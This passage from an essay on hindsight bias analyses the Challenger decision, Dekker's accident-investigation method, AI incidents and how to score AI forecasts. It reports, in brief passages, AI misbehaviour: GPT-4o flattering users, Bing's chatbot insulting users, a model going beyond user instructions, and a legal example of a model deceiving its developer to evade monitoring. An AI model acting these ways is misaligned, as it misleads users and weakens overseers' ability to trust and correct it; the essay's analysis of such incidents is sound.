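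The participants could also have learned more from the data they had. They compared temperatures only among flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found one. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage in the type of joint that later failed, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300. A stronger leak check introduced in 1984 may have contributed to the damage, but the pattern holds among the 15 flights after that change. All four cold flights had damage, as did two of the 11 warmer ones, which would happen by chance about once in 90.

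These calculations benefit a little from hindsight because they leave out the nozzle joints, which the participants had mixed in with the others. Damage also does not always mean failure, and all four cold flights returned safely. Four launches were too few for the Commission to call damage "almost a certainty" below 65°F. Still, the engineers had a physical reason to expect worse at lower temperatures. In Thiokol's 1985 tests, an O-ring at 100°F kept contact with a moving metal surface, one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

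Yudkowsky's argument therefore fits the years of O-ring damage better than the final night. In those years the joint was one of many problems, and a NASA official who approved flying with it in 1983 recalled the booster as "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. On the final night there was a specific and unusual objection to one launch. The explosion still wasn't certain, but a reasonable manager could have waited.

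Yudkowsky also argues that hindsight bias leads people to learn overly specific lessons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US regulators banned box-cutters from aircraft, when the broader lesson was to prepare for dangers nobody had anticipated. NASA's history partly supports this. After Challenger, the agency changed managers, procedures and safety offices, then lost Columbia because of a different part with a similar history. But broad lessons can be hard to apply. According to Vaughan, the Columbia board's directions for changing NASA's culture were vague, and the agency's leaders did not know how to follow them and hired a contractor to transform the culture in 36 months. Vaughan adds that judging the earlier reforms after Columbia also involves a hindsight problem, because nobody can see the accidents they may have prevented.

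### Dekker's new view of human error

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed a method for investigating accidents that is designed to avoid hindsight bias. In *Reconstructing Human Contributions to Accidents* (2002) and *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), he rejects the "old view" that human error causes accidents in favour of a "new view" that error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the organisation. The method assumes local rationality, the principle that people's actions made sense to them given their knowledge, goals and attention at the time. If an action looks senseless, the investigator probably hasn't yet understood the situation.

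Dekker warns against picking evidence by how well it fits the outcome. An investigator who suspects complacency can search months of records for complacent remarks and put them together so that they look like a pattern, though nobody at the time encountered them that way. The Commission's trail of O-ring memos is open to this objection, since a reader takes in nine years of warnings within an hour. Dunar and Waring complain that the inquiries of 1986 "tended to read history backwards" and ignored favourable tests. But their own account relies partly on what Marshall's managers said after the accident, when they had reasons to remember being confident.

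Dekker instead proposes that investigators build a timeline of the event, minute by minute where the records allow, and work out what each person could see, what they were attending to and what they were trying to do. Even if a reading was on a screen, an operator with five other things to watch may not have been able to notice it.

Critics worry that this way of thinking weakens accountability. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009), accept that most medical errors come from faulty systems, but argue that hospitals should penalise doctors who keep ignoring sound rules, such as those on hand washing. Dekker argues, in *Just Culture* (2007) and elsewhere, that people can be accountable without being blamed, by explaining what happened and helping to put it right. He also argues that fear of punishment makes them hide what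 others need to know.

The reply is persuasive about how to learn from an accident, but it doesn't settle who was at fault. Almost any decision, even a careless one, makes sense from the point of view of the person who made it once an investigator knows enough about them. Local rationality explains why Mulloy waived the launch constraint, but judging foreseeability means deciding whether a reasonable person in his position would have done so, which requires a standard from outside the situation.

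### Four AI incidents

To tell whether an AI incident was foreseeable or only looks that way in hindsight, it helps to ask what people knew beforehand, who knew it, and how many similar warnings there were.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report gives the kind of timeline that Dekker recommends. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not predict her path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second, because Uber had built in a delay to stop the car from reacting to false alarms. The operator had been looking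 at a phone.

Uber's developers knew, or could easily have known, that the software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A few months before the crash, the company had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. Five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed colleagues that the cars were routinely having accidents and that some operators seemed poorly trained, as The Information reported that December. The crash record by itself was a weak warning. The safety board counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's. Miller's email was much more specific, though nobody outside Uber knows how many other managers sent alarming emails that no serious crash followed. The design choices are better evidence of foreseeability, because they don't depend on picking one message out of many.

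The day after the crash that killed Herzberg, Tempe's police chief said it would have been difficult to avoid whether a human or the autonomous system was driving. In June the police reported that the operator had been streaming a television show and that the crash was "entirely avoidable". Hindsight bias cannot easily explain the change, since the police knew about the death both times. By June they had learned more about what the operator was doing.

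Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter, on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Peter Lee, then a Microsoft vice-president, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The exact attack may have been hard to predict, but the general kind was already public knowledge. A year earlier, Coca-Cola had stopped an automated Twitter campaign after the website Gawker tricked it into posting lines from *Mein Kampf*. Microsoft did have some reason for confidence, because its similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, had about 40 million users. But that experience came from a different setting and should have counted for less on a platform where strangers could compete to corrupt the bot.

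Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. Within days, users had published conversations in which it called itself Sydney, insulted them or declared its love. Microsoft wrote that chats of 15 or more questions could push the system into a tone it had not intended, and soon limited each chat to five turns. But in November 2022 a user had complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sidney was misbehaving, and quoted its rude replies. The post described much the same behaviour, but it was a single post on a very large forum and may have concerned an earlier model. It would be stronger evidence that the problem was foreseeable if Microsoft's trial records contained similar complaints, but those records are not public.

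OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update is the most useful of the four because it describes the favourable evidence as well as the warning. In April 2025 the company released a version that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says its automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases tested for sycophancy, and it decided to launch because the other evaluations and the trial had gone well.

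OpenAI now says it should have paid closer attention to the testers. That may be right, but "slightly off" is vague, and it's unclear from the account how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If they said it about every release, it was of little use as a warning. The missing evaluation is easier to criticise, because researchers had been publishing on sycophancy in language models for years, and avoiding it was one of OpenAI's own rules for model behaviour.

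### What investigators of AI incidents still lack

In all four cases the third question is the hardest to answer, because outsiders rarely see the warnings that weren't followed by an accident. Public records of AI failures don't solve this problem. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, modelled partly on aviation's records. The database collects published reports, and McGregor notes that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational. Such a database can show that a kind of failure has happened before, which bears on whether a company should have expected it, but not how often the same conditions were harmless.

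Records of near misses would help with that. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely. Definitions also differ on whether near misses count as incidents. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents that have caused harm, while California's SB 53 also covers some events before any harm occurs, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Comparing incidents reported under the two laws would therefore mean comparing different kinds of event.

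Automatic monitors also miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. More sensitive monitors would catch more, but they would also produce more alerts for staff to check, so the company would face the same problem Yudkowsky describes.

To rebuild an incident as Dekker recommends, investigators need logs of what the system and its users did, and records of who approved a change, which risks they accepted and what safeguards they relied on. Sidhu and colleagues found no agreed standard for what companies should monitor and report, and their proposed guidelines and reporting template are a first attempt at one. They also warn that the memory systems of AI agents may not preserve enough to trace an incident, especially when several agents interact. Keeping fuller logs, however, puts users'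 privacy at risk. The most valuable addition for judging foreseeability would be a dated record of the warnings a company considered and dismissed, made before anyone knew which of them mattered.

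## Who foresaw the progress of language models, and how can one tell?

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and many researchers found it disappointing. Half a year later researchers were "scrambling to pontificate about how they had predicted it all along", according to Gwern Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022). Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, names none of these researchers and was not neutral, having been an early enthusiast for such models. But the people in Fischhoff and Beyth's study of Nixon's trips misremembered their forecasts in much the same way, so people's memories are poor evidence of what they foresaw.

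Better evidence starts with a public statement dated before the event. It should describe something outsiders can check, and give a probability or at least a prediction clear enough to turn out wrong. Other informed people must have expected something different; otherwise the forecaster was only repeating common opinion. The forecaster's misses must count too. If 1,000 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 will get all five right, and readers will mostly hear about those 31.

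Histories written afterwards can't replace such a record. *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) describes research comparing versions of Wikipedia articles from before and after the same event. Most articles showed no hindsight bias, but those on disasters made the event look more foreseeable afterwards. Around one state election, people showed hindsight bias but the Wikipedia article didn't. Von der Beck also found that more biased authors wrote more biased texts, and that reading such a text can increase the reader's own bias. Wikipedia's rule that sources must be verifiable doesn't prevent such bias, because an author who knows the outcome may look only for causes that lead to it. A history of GPT-3 could likewise cite only real papers and still leave out everyone who had good reasons to expect failure. It is not yet known whether articles on AI share the problem.

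### Enthusiasts and sceptics about scale

Branwen's earlier essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), came out after GPT-3, so it cannot show that anyone foresaw that model. Branwen admits being surprised by it, and answers the question of whether anyone had predicted the result quantitatively with "Not that I know of."

In the essay, Branwen expected models 100 to 1,000 times larger and thought it increasingly plausible that "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally" from training them. By Branwen's account, Google Brain and DeepMind did not believe this at the time. The essay deserves credit for getting the direction right, but the claim had no date or probability, so nobody can score it. Branwen was wrong about how companies would react, calling it "unlikely that many entities will modify their research philosophies", let alone start an arms race. In 2022 Branwen predicted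 that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out six months later, and the large companies rushed to follow. Branwen has since marked this prediction as the most important wrong one in the list.

Among the sceptics, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made an unusually clear prediction in *larger language models may disappoint you*. Nostalgebraist expected that larger GPT models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that they would stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning, from which "little will come". This was wrong, since in July 2025 experimental language models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. In nostalgebraist's partial defence, size alone didn't produce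 the result, because developers had also added reinforcement learning and long stretches of reasoning before each answer.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. The text is more cautious than the title. Marcus wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", and that larger models were starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. If he meant that progress in reasoning would stall, he was badly wrong. He was right that models would go on stating falsehoods, though he did not say what error rate would have counted against that prediction. He also argued that neural networks would need to be combined with symbolic methods, and has since said that models that run computer code vindicate him. Many models do run code, but the gold-medal models of 2025 worked in ordinary language without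 a symbolic prover.

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a checkable bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage will pay $20,000 to charity if it can't, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if it can. The bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks AI has a more than 91% chance of succeeding. Marcus could take it even if he thought the chance was 90%, so it is much weaker evidence of what he believes.

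### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2022 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) is a much more detailed attempt. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote a history of each year in advance, each building on the one before. For 2025, he predicted that "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore" and that developers would instead let models run longer before answering. For 2026, he wrote, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." Both predictions fit what happened, and few people were writing such things in August 2021.

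*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) split the story's account of 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions. The grader's yearly figures add up to 19 fully right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong, though the printed totals for the last two groups are each one too low. The share fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. That is a strong record for a story Kokotajlo expected to diverge quickly from reality, but it falls short of "He got it all right", which Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* before listing exceptions. Alexander had just written a new scenario with Kokotajlo.

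The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and already knew the results when deciding which sentences counted as predictions and how difficult each had been. Every prediction marked wrong got a difficulty rating of at least three out of five. Kokotajlo may have missed only on hard questions, but a prediction also looks more speculative once one knows it failed, so someone should have rated the difficulty in 2021.

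In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo discusses the predictions he got wrong. He had expected new chip factories to end the shortage in 2024, AI assistants to learn by playing video games, and AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political territories. He also said he had been lucky to get the exact years right. He mostly conceded the point on propaganda, but added that AI propaganda's effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, or close to nothing. Since his prediction fits both possibilities, neither can count as evidence that it was right.

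In the essay, Kokotajlo challenges critics to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that is as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair reply to anyone who now calls its mistakes obvious. But the challenge doesn't show how much better he did than other well-informed people would have, because hardly any of them wrote down their expectations. He wrote the essay for a workshop on such scenarios, so grading any others written for it would help with that comparison.

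### Did Yudkowsky expect models to misunderstand human values?

Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warned for years that human values are too complex to state in a simple rule. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes literally and concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". Large language models can now discuss moral questions much as people do, so critics say the prediction failed.

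MIRI's writings contradict the claim that it predicted advanced AI would not understand what people want. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, titled a 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Matthew Barnett made a more careful criticism in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He accepts that MIRI expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but argues that MIRI thought it would be very difficult to put those values into a form a machine could use. GPT-4 can judge outcomes about as sensibly as most people, so this part of the problem looks easier than MIRI had suggested. Yudkowsky replied that the hard part had always been making a system act on such judgments.

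The old texts support Yudkowsky on what a superintelligence would know. They are less clear on Barnett's point, which is about how hard it would be to get a usable statement of human values out of a weaker system. Neither side had named a test in advance, such as whether a model would match ordinary people's answers to moral questions by some date. OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra could go beyond a user's instructions, which fits Yudkowsky's view that understanding human values is not enough. But he deserves little special credit for foreseeing this, because many people who disagree with him about extinction expected such failures too.

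### What one gold medal is worth

When forecasters give probabilities, two scores are commonly used to judge them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is measured in bits, so 50% scores one bit and 25% scores two. Lower is better on both scores, and forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. The scores differ most on extreme mistakes. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores 1 on the Brier score and infinitely many bits on the logarithmic score.

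In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the International Mathematical Olympiad with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress than he did. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the probability each gave that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. After the 2025 results, Christiano confirmed that an AI had met these conditions.

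At those bounds, Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so an observer who had trusted the two equally should move to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, in Yudkowsky's favour, a shift of one bit. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, a shift of about an eighth of a bit. Even if Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, a series of such bets would separate the two slowly, because Yudkowsky would usually lose a little and occasionally win a lot. He would gain an average of 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, per bet, so it would take roughly 130 independent bets to reach odds of 100 to 1.

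Christiano gave reasons to update even less. He and Yudkowsky had thought about the question for only a few hours, and it had little to do with their deeper disagreements. Yudkowsky had also thought gold unlikely, though less unlikely than Christiano had, and one commenter on Christiano's post guessed 30%, which was a better forecast than either of theirs.

Christiano had earlier put the probability at under 4% for the end of 2025, before looking at actual problems and medal thresholds, as he explained on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Holding him to that number would have made the odds 4 to 1. He also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the "hardest" problem, which he defined as problem 6, or problem 3 if that was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024 this meant problem 3, which a DeepMind system didn't solve. The system did solve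 problem 6, which only five contestants had managed, though it needed up to three days for some problems. In 2025 the hardest problem by this definition was problem 6, which Google's and OpenAI's models missed. These results fit Christiano's second forecast, but Yudkowsky had given no number to compare it with.

The medal also depended on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that five were just enough for gold. If one of them had been much harder, the same models would have missed gold and Christiano would have won the bet.

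### What groups of forecasters expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, published forecasts that he had commissioned from experienced forecasters. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of MATH, a set of competition problems, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the actual figure was 50.3%, a level the forecasters had not expected until around 2025. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (57.1% forecast, 67.5% actual), but overestimated progress on making image classifiers resistant to deliberately misleading inputs. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than they did, so the error on MATH was not limited to people outside the field.

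The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports the early results. The experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that AI achieved on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, while the superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. For Olympiad gold by 2025, the experts had given 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. The two groups were about equally accurate across all resolved questions, so the experts' advantage was specific to AI.

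Scores for forecasts of an AI gold medal by 2025, given that it happened (the tournament's question differed slightly from Christiano's):

| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 |
| Christiano, 2021 | 8% | 0.85 | 3.6 |
| Experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.5 |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | 16% | 0.71 | 2.6 |
| Commenter on Christiano's post | 30% | 0.49 | 1.7 |

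A single mistake, such as underestimating how quickly companies would improve their models' reasoning, would have made the superforecasters' forecasts worse on all four AI questions, so the questions are not independent tests of the superforecasters.

### Grading the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

A rule of guessing higher, which these results might suggest, would have failed in 2025. Respondents to a survey of forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. The same respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

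Those figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which Kokotajlo's organisation graded its own scenario, AI 2027. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the project reasonably averaged by category instead, which made the forecast look worse. On the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of the project's model but only 0.66 times the pace of its published curve, which contained an error. The lower figure is the fair measure of the public forecast, since readers had only the published curve.

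A forecast can also be right in some parts and badly wrong in others. According to a retrospective by Alexander, quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive was close on how much companies would spend. But it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve about 4-fold at the assumed rate and about 240-fold at the actual one.

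*situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. Of its eight major predictions, the grader judged three on track, one wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade. The "on track" verdicts are risky because a grader who already expects the outcome the essay predicts may see confirmation too soon. Von der Beck found that people who only thought they knew how an event had ended showed about as much hindsight bias as people who really knew. The scorecard guards against this bias by stating in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

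*hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a format that is easier to score. For each of five kinds of task, it gives AI about an 80% chance of doing one thing by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. If those probabilities are right, the average Brier score should be near 0.16. Ten forecasts are still very few, because even with perfect probabilities and independent outcomes, there would be a 12% chance that six or fewer of them had the more likely outcome.

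Researchers can collect many more forecasts by giving AI systems questions about past events, but the systems may already have access to the answers. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2023 question set that includes who will win the 2024 US presidential election. A model trained later may have the result in its training data, and a search tool may return articles published after the supposed date of the forecast. Telling the model to ignore the outcome is not a reliable remedy, just as it was not for Fischhoff's students.

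Alur and colleagues built a filter to detect such leaks. Their forecasting system matched superforecasters on one standard set of questions and did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market. They also tested it on markets that were still open, where no answer existed to leak, and it was competitive with market prices in a modest sample. Open questions are the safer test, but researchers can't score the forecasts until the outcomes are known.
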